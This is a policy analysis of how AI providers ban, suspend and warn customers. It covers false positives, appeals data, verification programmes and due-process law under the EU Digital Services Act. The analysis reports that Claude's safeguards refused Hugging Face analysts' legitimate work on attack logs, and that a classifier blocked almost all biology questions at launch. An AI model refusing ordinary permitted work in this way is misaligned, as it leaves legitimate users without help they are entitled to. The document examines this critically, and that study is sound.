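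Anthropic also reviews appeals against its own bans. If its reviewers make the same error as a detector, they will uphold the wrongful ban, and it will appear in the statistics as a sound one. A low reversal rate can mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviewers were hard to persuade. (For comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed to them.) Some reversals may not correct a mistake, for instance if Anthropic gives a real offender a second chance.

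Independent reviewers could settle much of this by re-examining 1,000 bans chosen at random, including bans nobody appealed. If they found 15 mistakes, the true share of wrongful bans would probably be between about 0.8% and 2.5%, a far narrower range than anyone can get from appeals. The audit would still miss mistakes that don't show up in the records, such as banning a novelist whose chats look exactly like an attacker's.

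### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse for child-safety reports.

Anthropic breaks down its reports to NCMEC by type of evidence. Of the 15,079 reports in the same six months, 12,614 came from hash-matching against known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Most of the reports therefore rest on hash matches, which are much stronger evidence than a classifier's output. Anthropic could break down its 11.4 million bans in the same way, and readers could then judge the risk of error much better.

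OpenAI reports on its moderation in the European Union, as the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires, but the figures are hard to turn into a count of banned people. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under "suspension" and counts two actions when it removes a piece of content and also closes the account. The letter cautions that the data may not be comparable with other services or other years. The EU has since put ChatGPT in its "very large" category, which brings extra duties. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI had four months to comply and that the duties include assessing risks to users' fundamental rights. A wrongful ban could reasonably count as such a risk, but the DSA would not oblige OpenAI to publish its error rate for the rest of the world.

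### Bans that providers took back in 2026

On Friday 17 April, Anthropic cut off the company Belo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), more than 60 accounts stopped working, and Anthropic told Belo in a vague email that it had broken the usage policy. Staff lost the conversation histories and connections to other software that they relied on every day. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained on X, and the company regained access after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. Anthropic did not tell Belo which activity had triggered it.

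On 5 June, OpenAI wrongly suspended many unrelated accounts at once. It said on its status page that "an issue" had caused the suspensions, but not what the issue was or how many people it affected. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which records the times of the updates, OpenAI admitted the error about two hours after its first notice, was still finding more affected users that evening, and closed the incident the next morning. It restored the accounts, emailed their owners and worked to fix the affected subscriptions and credits. Because OpenAI did this without waiting for each user to appeal, a count of successful appeals would miss most of these errors.

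In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) describes appealing a ban immediately and being turned down, then seeing OpenAI restore the accounts of people who had not appealed. A member of OpenAI's support staff replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. He added that support cannot reverse a final decision or start a second review. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If Madbaron is right, OpenAI has recorded a mistaken ban as a correct one that survived an appeal.

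The October case depended on what OpenAI's rules meant. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes it in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). A security researcher known as log4j had been reverse engineering a Samsung television, taking its software apart to learn how it works. On 23 October, two days after he published the work, OpenAI closed his account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". He said the television was his own, he had worked locally, and he had never used OpenAI's models to build an attack. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email did not mention reverse engineering.

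Other people who used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for similar work reported warnings and restrictions. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, who called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and said that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. If so, a higher standard of proof might not have saved log4j's account, because a reviewer could have been certain that he had reverse-engineered the television's software and still been wrong that the rules forbade it.

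In November, Google disabled the entire account of a developer named Noah while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its coding app. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. The ban had nothing to do with how anyone used AI. Google restored the account within a day and promised to let more people recover suspended accounts through a text message. It also said that when people misuse its AI tools, its standard approach is to warn them first and then disable only the tool concerned.

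Millions of people saw Noah's post, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised to fix the problem. Belo and log4j also drew wide attention before they got their accounts back. The known errors are therefore a skewed sample, mostly cases in which the customer could attract an audience or the provider noticed the fault itself. Serious mistakes do happen, but we can't estimate how often from these cases.

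### Work that looks like misuse

Security research produces many ambiguous flags because defenders and attackers handle the same material. According to 新智元, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to investigate a break-in by one of OpenAI's internal models. Its analysts first tried Claude, but Claude's safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and refused many of the requests. The analysts then used an open-weight model on their own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Anthropic's restrictions also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*.

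Biology and chemistry raise the same difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers* tested its filters on scientific content as well as everyday chemistry questions, which was sensible because an average can hide a high error rate for a small group. In the example of a million accounts, suppose that 5,000 innocent customers work on pathogens or computer security and receive half of the 1,000 false flags. The detector would then flag 10% of them and 0.05% of everyone else, while its overall false-positive rate stayed at only 0.1%.

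For these customers, reading the conversation more carefully may not help much, because a virologist and an attacker could ask for the same protocol in the same words. The differences between them are mostly outside the chat, such as an employer, a laboratory or a record of published work. A provider can check those, which gives the reviewer evidence that the detector did not have. The check is far from perfect, since a real scientist can have bad intentions and a self-taught researcher may have no employer to name.

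Fiction is harder to verify, because anyone can claim to be writing a novel. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise harmful requests even when people disguise them "through clever framing or roleplay scenarios". A reviewer can ask whether the story needs the detail the user wants. A murder mystery needs a believable poison, but rarely the exact dose and a supplier. Some novelists research far more than they use, though, so an excessive request is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the user plans to poison someone. The provider can refuse to supply the dose without deciding whether the user is really a novelist, which it needs to do only if it also wants to ban them.

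### Stolen keys and linked accounts

An API key works for anyone who has it. If a thief steals a company's key and uses it to write phishing emails, the provider's records will show misuse under the company's name. The detector is right to flag the account, but a ban that treats the company as the culprit is a false positive. Precision can therefore overstate how often bans fall on customers who did something wrong. In the example, 94 misused accounts and 50 innocent ones remained after human review. If thieves were behind 20 of the 94, precision would still be 65%, but only 51% of the bans would fall on customers who had done something wrong.

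If a thief uses a customer's stolen key to write phishing emails, human review of the text won't reveal the theft, since the emails really are phishing emails. A sudden change of location, language or volume can suggest theft, but the customer may also have travelled, hired staff abroad or launched a popular product. Google's systems were checking for this kind of hijacking when they locked Noah out of his own account. If the provider suspects theft, it can cancel the key and ask the customer to create a new one, which stops the thief without treating the owner as a criminal.

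Some misuse shows up only when investigators compare several accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank based in Israel. A request for a social media post about such an institute looks like routine office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started from AI-generated posts and found a much wider operation, including a website that published copied academic work under false names and efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. The website made the case much stronger because it was evidence of deception that did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the chats.

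A shared payment card or device is weaker evidence. On 8 November 2026, many people reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), the bans fell mainly on accounts that had resold API credit, shared subscriptions or passed Codex access on to others, but some people said they had done none of this. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that the bans also hit accounts opened in bulk and accounts that shared a card or device. Some users told the outlet that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to accounts it had already banned. OpenAI's support staff pointed people to the appeal form and gave no reason for the bans, so it is unclear how many were mistakes.

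A card that pays for thirty accounts may belong to a reseller, but a family or a small firm may also use one card to pay for four. Linking accounts can also turn one wrongful ban into several. If OpenAI wrongly bans one member of the family, the shared card becomes evidence against the other three. They can't clear themselves by explaining their own conversations with ChatGPT, because the accusation concerns someone else's account.

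## Warnings, limits and suspensions short of termination

Providers can take many steps between doing nothing and closing an account, and a milder step can often rest on weaker evidence. If four family members share a payment card and OpenAI bans one of their accounts, the shared card could not justify closing the other three. It might justify asking those three people to confirm who they are, which would take an honest customer a few minutes.

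### When a suspension needs less proof than a ban

The threshold formula, W/(W + dM), works for any sanction as long as W and d describe that sanction. In the earlier example, termination did 1 unit of harm to an innocent customer, prevented all 9 units of a misuser's harm and had a threshold of 10%. Suppose a one-week suspension does a twentieth as much harm to the innocent customer and prevents a tenth of the misuser's harm, so W is 0.05 and d is 0.1. The threshold falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%.

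A suspension needs less proof than termination only if it reduces the loss to an innocent customer by more than it reduces the benefit. The threshold fell here because the loss dropped twentyfold and the benefit only tenfold. If a misuser waited out the week and the suspension prevented only a fiftieth as much harm as termination would, the threshold would be 22%, higher than for termination. The loss may also be more than a twentieth of the loss from termination, because a business whose product runs on the model could lose many of its own customers in a week offline. If the week harmed the business half as much as a permanent ban, with the benefit still a tenth, the threshold would be 36%.

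A suspension also gives the provider time to investigate. Suppose 8 of 100 flagged accounts belong to misusers, and a week's review would identify 90% of the misusers but mistake 5% of the innocent customers for misusers.

| What the provider does | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Leaves all 100 accounts open | 72 |
| Terminates all 100 | 92 |
| Suspends all 100 for a week, then reopens them | 69 |
| Reviews them for a week while they stay open, then terminates those the reviewer condemns | 18 |
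| Suspends them during the review, then terminates those the reviewer condemns | 15 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the review. Suspending the accounts during the review helps a little more, because misusers can't use them in the meantime. A suspension that expires without a review achieves very little.

### OpenAI's steps

OpenAI says it introduced a series of measures for API customers with GPT-5. The mildest is a delay, in which OpenAI may hold back the answer to a request that looks risky while it runs more checks. If the request fails them, the user gets no answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Even a faint suspicion can justify the delay, because an innocent user loses only a few seconds or one answer.

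If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. The customer's reaction to the warning is new evidence. If misusers carried on after a warning four times as often as innocent customers did, carrying on would raise a 5% probability of misuse to 17%, enough for termination in the example above. But a vaccine laboratory would carry on too, because the flagged requests are its daily work, so its persistence would be almost no evidence of misuse.

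OpenAI can also block a single end user. Customers may send a safety identifier with each request, a code that lets OpenAI tell their end users apart. After a "high confidence" violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier, and later requests that carry it fail. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The organisation keeps its access, but the sanction is harsh for the end user, who has no OpenAI account to appeal from. A block that OpenAI can't lift should need as much proof as a termination, but OpenAI doesn't say what probability counts as high confidence.

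OpenAI says that when it finds problematic content in ChatGPT, it typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and that it bans people for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. It distinguishes between warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent closures, and users can request a review of each. OpenAI may close an account if the user does not fix a problem within the time stated in a warning.

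### Suspensions for suspected hacking

OpenAI's cybersecurity rules are similar to the one-week suspension in the calculation. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its most capable models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Customers who want access back "before the 7-day period ends" must contact support. OpenAI says that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may flag legitimate security work.

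If the organisation sends no safety identifiers, everyone in it may lose access. If it sends them, OpenAI may revoke access for only the end user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI does not mention review or warnings when it describes revoking access for a whole organisation. Read literally, this means the sanction that affects the most people has the fewest safeguards. It would make more sense for that sanction to have the most, since a mistake about an organisation does far more harm than a mistake about one of its users.

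Some organisations have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. For these customers, OpenAI also checks individual requests, which partly makes up for the lack of records to review later. It may return an error partway through an answer, and these customers can still lose access if they exceed the thresholds.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its possible responses but does not say that one must come before another. Belo, the company that lost more than 60 accounts in April 2026, seems to have had no warning. According to NDTV, Anthropic told Belo that its team had reviewed the signals from its automated system before revoking access. If so, human review did not prevent the mistake. A milder first step, such as asking Belo about the activity, would have given Belo a chance to correct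 the mistake before 60 people had to stop work.

Anthropic is more gradual with individual answers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier detects a risky biology question, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate many honest users. In August it narrowed the classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. A provider can defend so many false positives when the only result is a weaker answer, but not if it uses the same classifier to close accounts.

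Google's published rules don't quite agree with one another. *Abuse monitoring* lists four steps for Gemini API customers: an email to understand what they are doing, limits on their usage, a temporary suspension and, "as a last resort, and for serious violations", permanent closure. Closure can extend to "other Google services". The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's Google account, which might include their email and photos.

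Both rules are harsher than the standard approach Google described after it mistakenly banned Noah. Google said it warns the user and then disables only the AI tool and, according to Sharma, added that this would not affect the rest of the user's account. The statement is newer than the copies of the two policies, which date from February and July, so Google may have changed its practice. "Standard approach" also leaves room for exceptions. The difference matters a great deal for W, because losing the email address that resets every other password can do far more harm than losing a chatbot.

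Google has not always warned users before suspending them, at least in disputes over how they connected to its tools. In Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini*, developers complained that Google had blocked paying users without notice for using Antigravity or Gemini through outside software, and said they would have preferred an error message. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a user called vrbarros reported being suspended after a few hours' use and suspected that a browser extension for tracking usage limits was the cause. A forum reply said that Google was already rolling out an automated "unban" for all affected accounts.

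Of the four companies, Microsoft most clearly offers customers a chance to respond before it cuts them off. When Microsoft confirms abuse of its Azure OpenAI service, it emails the customer, who can typically explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Google's process for cloud customers is looser, and its staff "may" ask them for clarification.

Microsoft can also block first. In May 2026, a moderator on its support forum told Le (2026), who was using free credits for startups, that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the account's Azure OpenAI resource. The moderator said this was an intentional safety measure that unusual usage patterns can trigger. Le had refused to pay for a support request about the problem. A temporary block does little harm to an innocent customer only if it is easy to get lifted.

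### Punishing an organisation for one end user

Suppose one learner uses the language app to write scam messages that would do 9 units of harm, while shutting off the whole app would do 100 units of harm to its maker and the other learners. Even if the provider were certain about the scammer, shutting off the app would do far more harm than it prevented, because most of the loss would fall on people nobody suspects. Only a catastrophic threat, such as a learner seeking help with a pathogen, could justify shutting off the whole app on slight evidence, and then only if the provider had no narrower way to stop that learner.

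In less extreme cases, a provider should have evidence against the organisation itself before cutting it off. That evidence could show that the organisation exists to misuse the model, or that it knows about an abusive user and does nothing. A warning helps to establish that the organisation knew. An app maker that receives OpenAI's email, can identify the offender and does nothing for seven days has chosen to tolerate the abuse. The same can't be said if it is unable to identify the offender, though a provider might fairly ask why a large app with registered users keeps no record of who sent what.

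Safety identifiers make the narrower sanction possible. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to turn each username or email address into a scrambled code, so OpenAI can recognise the same person's requests without learning who the person is. For people who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session code instead. OpenAI says the identifiers reduce the chance that one user's misuse disrupts access for everyone else.

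It is slightly odd that a customer who meets all of OpenAI's requirements may still lose access for a stranger's acts because it didn't provide identifiers, which OpenAI only recommends. Since OpenAI explains the consequences, a company with a legal team has arguably accepted the risk, but that argument is weaker for a hobbyist who copied a code sample. If whole organisations can lose access for lack of identifiers, OpenAI should probably require them from any app above a certain size.

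Identifiers also have technical limits. OpenAI warns that they do not carry over between its interfaces, so a customer must send them separately for text, images and voice. It also asks customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. An app that doesn't require a login can hardly do this, because each new session gets a new identifier. A dishonest customer could also invent an identifier for every request and make one abuser look like thousands of people. Identifiers therefore help a provider isolate a bad user only if the provider has some reason to trust the customer who assigns them.

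Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* describes a similar option, in which customers can pass along scrambled user IDs to help Anthropic locate violations more precisely. Anthropic does not promise to spare the rest of the organisation in return. Microsoft designed a report that scores potentially abusive end users and lets the app's developer decide how to respond. This suits an honest developer, who knows the users better than Microsoft does, but the report would tip off a developer who was complicit in the abuse.

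Intermediaries can make it harder for a provider to tell users apart. Vercel, which runs a gateway between apps and several companies' models, lets developers attach a safety identifier to requests. Without one, a provider may see only a large stream of mixed traffic, which was the problem in a 2026 biology case. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life-science researchers, including virologists with civilian and military ties. A provider that can't tell which user sent each request could still refuse the platform's questions about dangerous pathogens and allow its other requests.

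A provider has less excuse for sanctioning everyone in an employer's workspace, because people there have personal logins. Even if one person at Belo had broken the rules, Anthropic could have suspended that person's account while it asked the company about the others.

### Proving good faith in advance

Security and biology researchers often need answers that a provider would refuse to give a stranger. Providers now offer some of them verified access, which requires customers to give evidence of their identity and work before asking for such answers. This moves part of the burden of proof to the customer and gives the provider evidence from outside the conversation.

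Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking software flaws, and its applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm they have basic security controls. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems and is open only to organisations. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. For Specialized Access, which covers systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government.

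OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. OpenAI says that to join Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI relaxes refusals in its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only for Red customers, so an independent researcher with Blue access gets the same refusals from them as someone outside the programme.

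Biology programmes have more requirements. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable institution and a research purpose that fits its mission. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms, and name someone to watch for insider threats. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and it still blocks help with weapons.

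Verification can be strong evidence that a user is honest. Suppose that one in 100 people who ask for help with attack software is a criminal, and that 80% of the honest people but only 5% of the criminals get verified. About one in 1,600 verified users is then a criminal. Among unverified users, the share of criminals rises from 1% to nearly 5%, because most of the honest people have been verified. A provider that treated the lack of verification as a warning sign would be right that unverified users are more likely to be criminals, but about 95% of the people it suspected would be innocent.

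Many of them could not have qualified. Anthropic's programme excludes the free plan, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. A self-taught biologist has no institution to name. According to an excerpt of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, about its specialised biology model, organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement, and a separate academic plan is for laboratories at US universities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced global availability in September, but only for eligible organisations. Microsoft likewise lets customers turn off its content filters or change its abuse monitoring only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, which excludes most small firms.

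Some exclusions have nothing to do with the applicant's own conduct. Under an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse an organisation because of its legal environment, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm can't overcome these concerns by proving its good intentions. But the refusal is limited, since the firm keeps access to Anthropic's ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

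Customers who qualify get little protection in return. Anthropic may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms allow termination without a refund. OpenAI also admits that a technical error in its own verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A customer who has handed over a passport and a description of their work has given the provider good reason to ask questions before revoking access, and providers could easily promise in their terms to do so.

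### Whether warnings help dangerous users

The main objection to graduated sanctions is that a warning alerts dangerous users that the provider has noticed them, which gives them time to finish what they were doing, move to another account or disguise the next request. A seven-day period may suit a careless app maker, but a fraudster can send many messages in a week.

Supporters of warnings can reply that the provider can refuse dangerous requests in the meantime. OpenAI returns errors for high-risk requests as it sends its warning, and Anthropic blocks requests for things like ransomware in real time, whoever asks. If a filter stopped 90% of the harm a misuser would do during the week, a suspension could prevent only the remaining 10%. The probability of misuse needed to justify a suspension would then rise from about 5% to 36%, so at lower probabilities the provider should block the dangerous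 answers and leave the rest of the account open. If the filter stopped only half the harm, the threshold would be 10%.

How well blocking individual requests works depends on the misuse. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in themselves, so refusing to give them removes most of what the model could contribute. A scam email may look like any other sales message, so a filter that blocked it would also block a lot of legitimate marketing. Against fraud, a short suspension on moderate evidence makes more sense than a warning, especially if the account is new and its holder has little to lose. A warning is more useful when the account belongs to an established business, because the scammer may be using a stolen key that the business can cancel.

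A provider can also block an answer without deciding who is asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases of biological misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked a request and only later discovered that the researchers were using an outside platform to get around its regional restrictions. The platform automatically sent rejected prompts to another developer's model. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have prevented little, but a ban would have had the same problem.

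A refusal gives an attacker some information, since the attacker can keep rephrasing a question until it gets through. But repeated attempts are also evidence against the attacker, and the provider can move from blocking answers to suspending the account as they accumulate. The provider can also keep its warnings vague so that they reveal less, though this hurts honest customers. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer building ordinary business software complained that neither the warning nor the reply to his appeal identified the prompt that had caused the problem, so he did not know what to change.

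The reply is weakest when the danger does not come from the model's answers. Someone planning to attack a town hall may ask only about its opening hours, and no filter would block that. A warning might deter the person or prompt them to act sooner, and closing the account would not stop them. When the risk to other people is imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police, who can find the person and intervene.

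## Notice, reasons and appeal in content moderation

A provider that acts on slight evidence will sometimes cut off an innocent customer, and often only the customer knows the fact that would reveal the mistake. That fact helps only if the customer learns what the provider suspects and somebody considers the customer's reply. Social media companies were closing accounts in large numbers long before AI companies were, and since 2024 European law has regulated how they treat the people they exclude.

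Lawyers use the term "due process" for the protections owed to a person facing a serious loss. The person receives notice of the decision, learns the reasons for it, has a chance to answer them, and has the case decided by someone impartial, who gains nothing from either outcome. Each protection is worth much less without the others. The ChatGPT user rvarella was notified of a ban and could appeal it, but was not given the reasons for it and so could not answer them.

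### Why the Constitution does not protect a banned customer

The due process clauses of the U.S. Constitution restrain governments, which can imprison people and take their property. A company can usually only refuse to deal with someone, who may then go elsewhere. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), as summarised by Justia, is a Supreme Court decision about a private operator of public television channels. It held that a private body doesn't become a "state actor" just because it holds a government licence or monopoly, or because the state regulates it heavily. The body would have to perform a function that only governments have traditionally performed. Offering people a forum for speech doesn't qualify, and offering them a chatbot presumably doesn't either.

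Some users have argued that government pressure turned a company into an arm of the state. Goldman (2026), in *TikTok Isn't a U.S. State Actor (So Far)*, describes the case of Brooks, who lost two TikTok accounts. The court dismissed his claim in January because he had not shown that the government made TikTok act against particular views. Goldman, a law professor, considers the result fragile because the federal government played a large part in TikTok's sale. An AI customer might have a better constitutional claim if a government agency had told the provider to close that specific account.

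Tourkochoriti (2026) contrasts American and EU law. American law protects the platform's own freedom of speech and relies on competition to give excluded users alternatives, while EU law gives those users procedural rights against the platform. Competition helps only customers who can easily switch.

Customers could also rely on a contract, if it promised them notice or an appeal. Goldman's *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* discusses two decisions that judges in the same California district issued on 28 April 2026. Both concerned Section 230, a statute that protects online services from many lawsuits over what they publish or remove. The court in *Tate v. Meta* held that the statute also barred claims about missing notice and appeals, while the court in *Ligon v. Meta* held that it did not, because sending notices and hearing appeals is not publishing. The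 users still lost both cases. The Tate brothers' lawyer could not find any promise of notice or an appeal in Meta's documents, even during an hour-long hearing.

According to Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, Germany's highest civil court held that Facebook's terms were ineffective because the company had not agreed to warn users before blocking their accounts, give the reason and let them respond. The court reached this result without treating Facebook as a state, so a private contract can give users something close to due process.

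### How much procedure a cut-off firm should get

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process a government owes someone. Eldridge had received disability benefits until officials concluded that he was no longer disabled, and he argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which more procedure would reduce it, and the burden of that procedure on the government.

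The test does not bind AI providers, but one could still use it. Suppose the provider is about to cut off the maker of the language-learning app over suspected scam messages.

The app maker's interest is in some ways stronger than Eldridge's. The Court allowed the full hearing to come later partly because Eldridge would receive all his back payments if he won. The app maker would get nothing for the customers it lost, since Anthropic, for one, accepts no liability for a business's losses from a suspension. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before welfare payments were stopped, because recipients might lose "the very means by which to live" while they waited. A start-up that depends entirely on one model and has a month's cash left is in a similar position, unlike a bank that already uses three providers' models.

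Courts can misjudge how much a temporary loss will hurt. The majority in *Mathews* assumed that other income and public assistance would cushion a disabled worker. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost its home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

The Court thought deciding disability cases on paper carried a fairly low risk of error, because they usually depended on medical reports by doctors who had examined the worker. It distinguished them from welfare cases, where officials often had to decide whether someone was telling the truth. A ban for planning fraud resembles a welfare case, so an exchange with the customer could prevent many more mistakes there than in a ban for using an unsupported country's address, which resembles a disability case.

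The burden on the provider includes staff time and any harm a real misuser does during the delay. Spending five minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have taken 950,000 hours, or about six months' work for a thousand people. Most of that time would probably have gone to fake accounts whose owners had no defense to offer. Emailing a company with sixty employees would take very little time by comparison. The Court also worried that if benefits continued until a hearing, nearly everybody would ask for one. Fraudsters would likewise have an incentive to appeal if doing so kept their accounts open.

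Under this test, a provider must give an established business a written explanation and a few days to respond before terminating its account, while blocking the dangerous requests in the meantime. For a free account opened yesterday, notice and an appeal after termination may be enough.

Eldridge lost, but he had received much more procedural protection than most AI customers get. Before stopping his payments, officials told him their tentative conclusion, summarised the evidence, let a representative see the file and invited a written reply.

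### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gives users several of these protections. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply only to online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. Most small firms are exempt from these three articles.

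If a hosting service closes or suspends an account because of something the user provided, Article 17 requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" by the day the restriction starts. The company must give the facts it relied on, the law or contract term at issue, and the ways to contest the decision. If automated tools found the content or helped make the decision, it must disclose that too. A vague email about breaking the usage policy, like the one Belo received from Anthropic, would probably fall short. But the company doesn't have to explain how sure it was, and it can send the reasons when it cuts the user off, although the German court wanted them earlier.

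Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can fully automate its first decision, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it to automation alone. EU lawmakers therefore accepted more errors in first decisions and relied on people to catch them when users complain.

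Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. Its members' pay cannot depend on the outcome. Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose its decision on the platform.

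Article 23 comes closest to a standard for suspension. Platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post "manifestly illegal" content, for a reasonable time and after a warning. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could tell it is illegal without analysing it. The platform must consider how many such items the user posted, what proportion of the user's posts they were, how serious they are and, where it can tell, what the user intended.

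These factors would help with a question that Anthropic's warnings for API customers leave open: whether a threshold counts violations or measures their share of all requests. If learners send two million requests through the language app and 200 of them are for scam messages, the number is worrying but the share is only 0.01%. Article 23's approach would require the provider to consider both the number and the share, along with the harm the scams could do and whether the app maker meant to help the scammers.

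Article 23 sets out when a platform must suspend someone, but platforms may act sooner under their own terms, and the Act expressly allows stricter measures for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. The Act also doesn't always require strong evidence. Under Article 18, a hosting service must tell the authorities when information gives rise to "a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life. The two questions about the town hall are far from manifestly illegal, but together with a threat they might create that suspicion. A low threshold makes some sense for a referral because the police can investigate before anyone punishes the user, although a mistaken police visit can itself do serious harm.

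### Which AI services the Act covers

Chatbots fit these categories badly. A service that stores a user's chat history looks like a hosting service, so Article 17 arguably applies to a ban over what the user wrote. But the rights to complain and to go to an outside body belong to users of online platforms, which distribute content to the public, and a private chat does not reach the public. An API customer with zero data retention may have no claim under any of these articles. Bans for living in an unsupported country or competing with the provider probably fall outside the articles too, because such bans do not depend on what the customer wrote.

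Anthropic takes a limited view of its duties under the DSA. Its first DSA report covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. The report's overview does not list those aspects, but it mentions systems that detect violations, a way for users to report them, action against accounts and the blocking of illegal web addresses in search results. Anthropic also says the EU's reporting template does not always suit a service like Claude. On this reading, a user in France whom Anthropic bans over a private chat may have fewer rights than one whom a social network bans over a public post.

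The Act's heaviest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Anthropic says its own number was well below that in the six months to October 2025. ChatGPT is already in the "very large" category, but a private conversation with it still isn't a public post. Article 15 may be more useful to AI customers. It requires all but small companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It applies only to services within the Act's scope, but the information it requires is much the same as what is missing from the published ban figures.

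### How often appeals succeed

Large social platforms provide much more data than AI companies do. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) makes clear that the 30% reversal rate reported by the European Commission covers hidden posts and removed content as well as closed accounts. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, by Maynard, adds up figures from the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest, gives its results in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

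| Appeals | Decisions | In the user's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Very large platforms' own complaint systems, July–December 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies, July–December 2025 (Maynard) | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| The same, only where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| The same, only account suspensions where it saw the content | under 150 | 35% |

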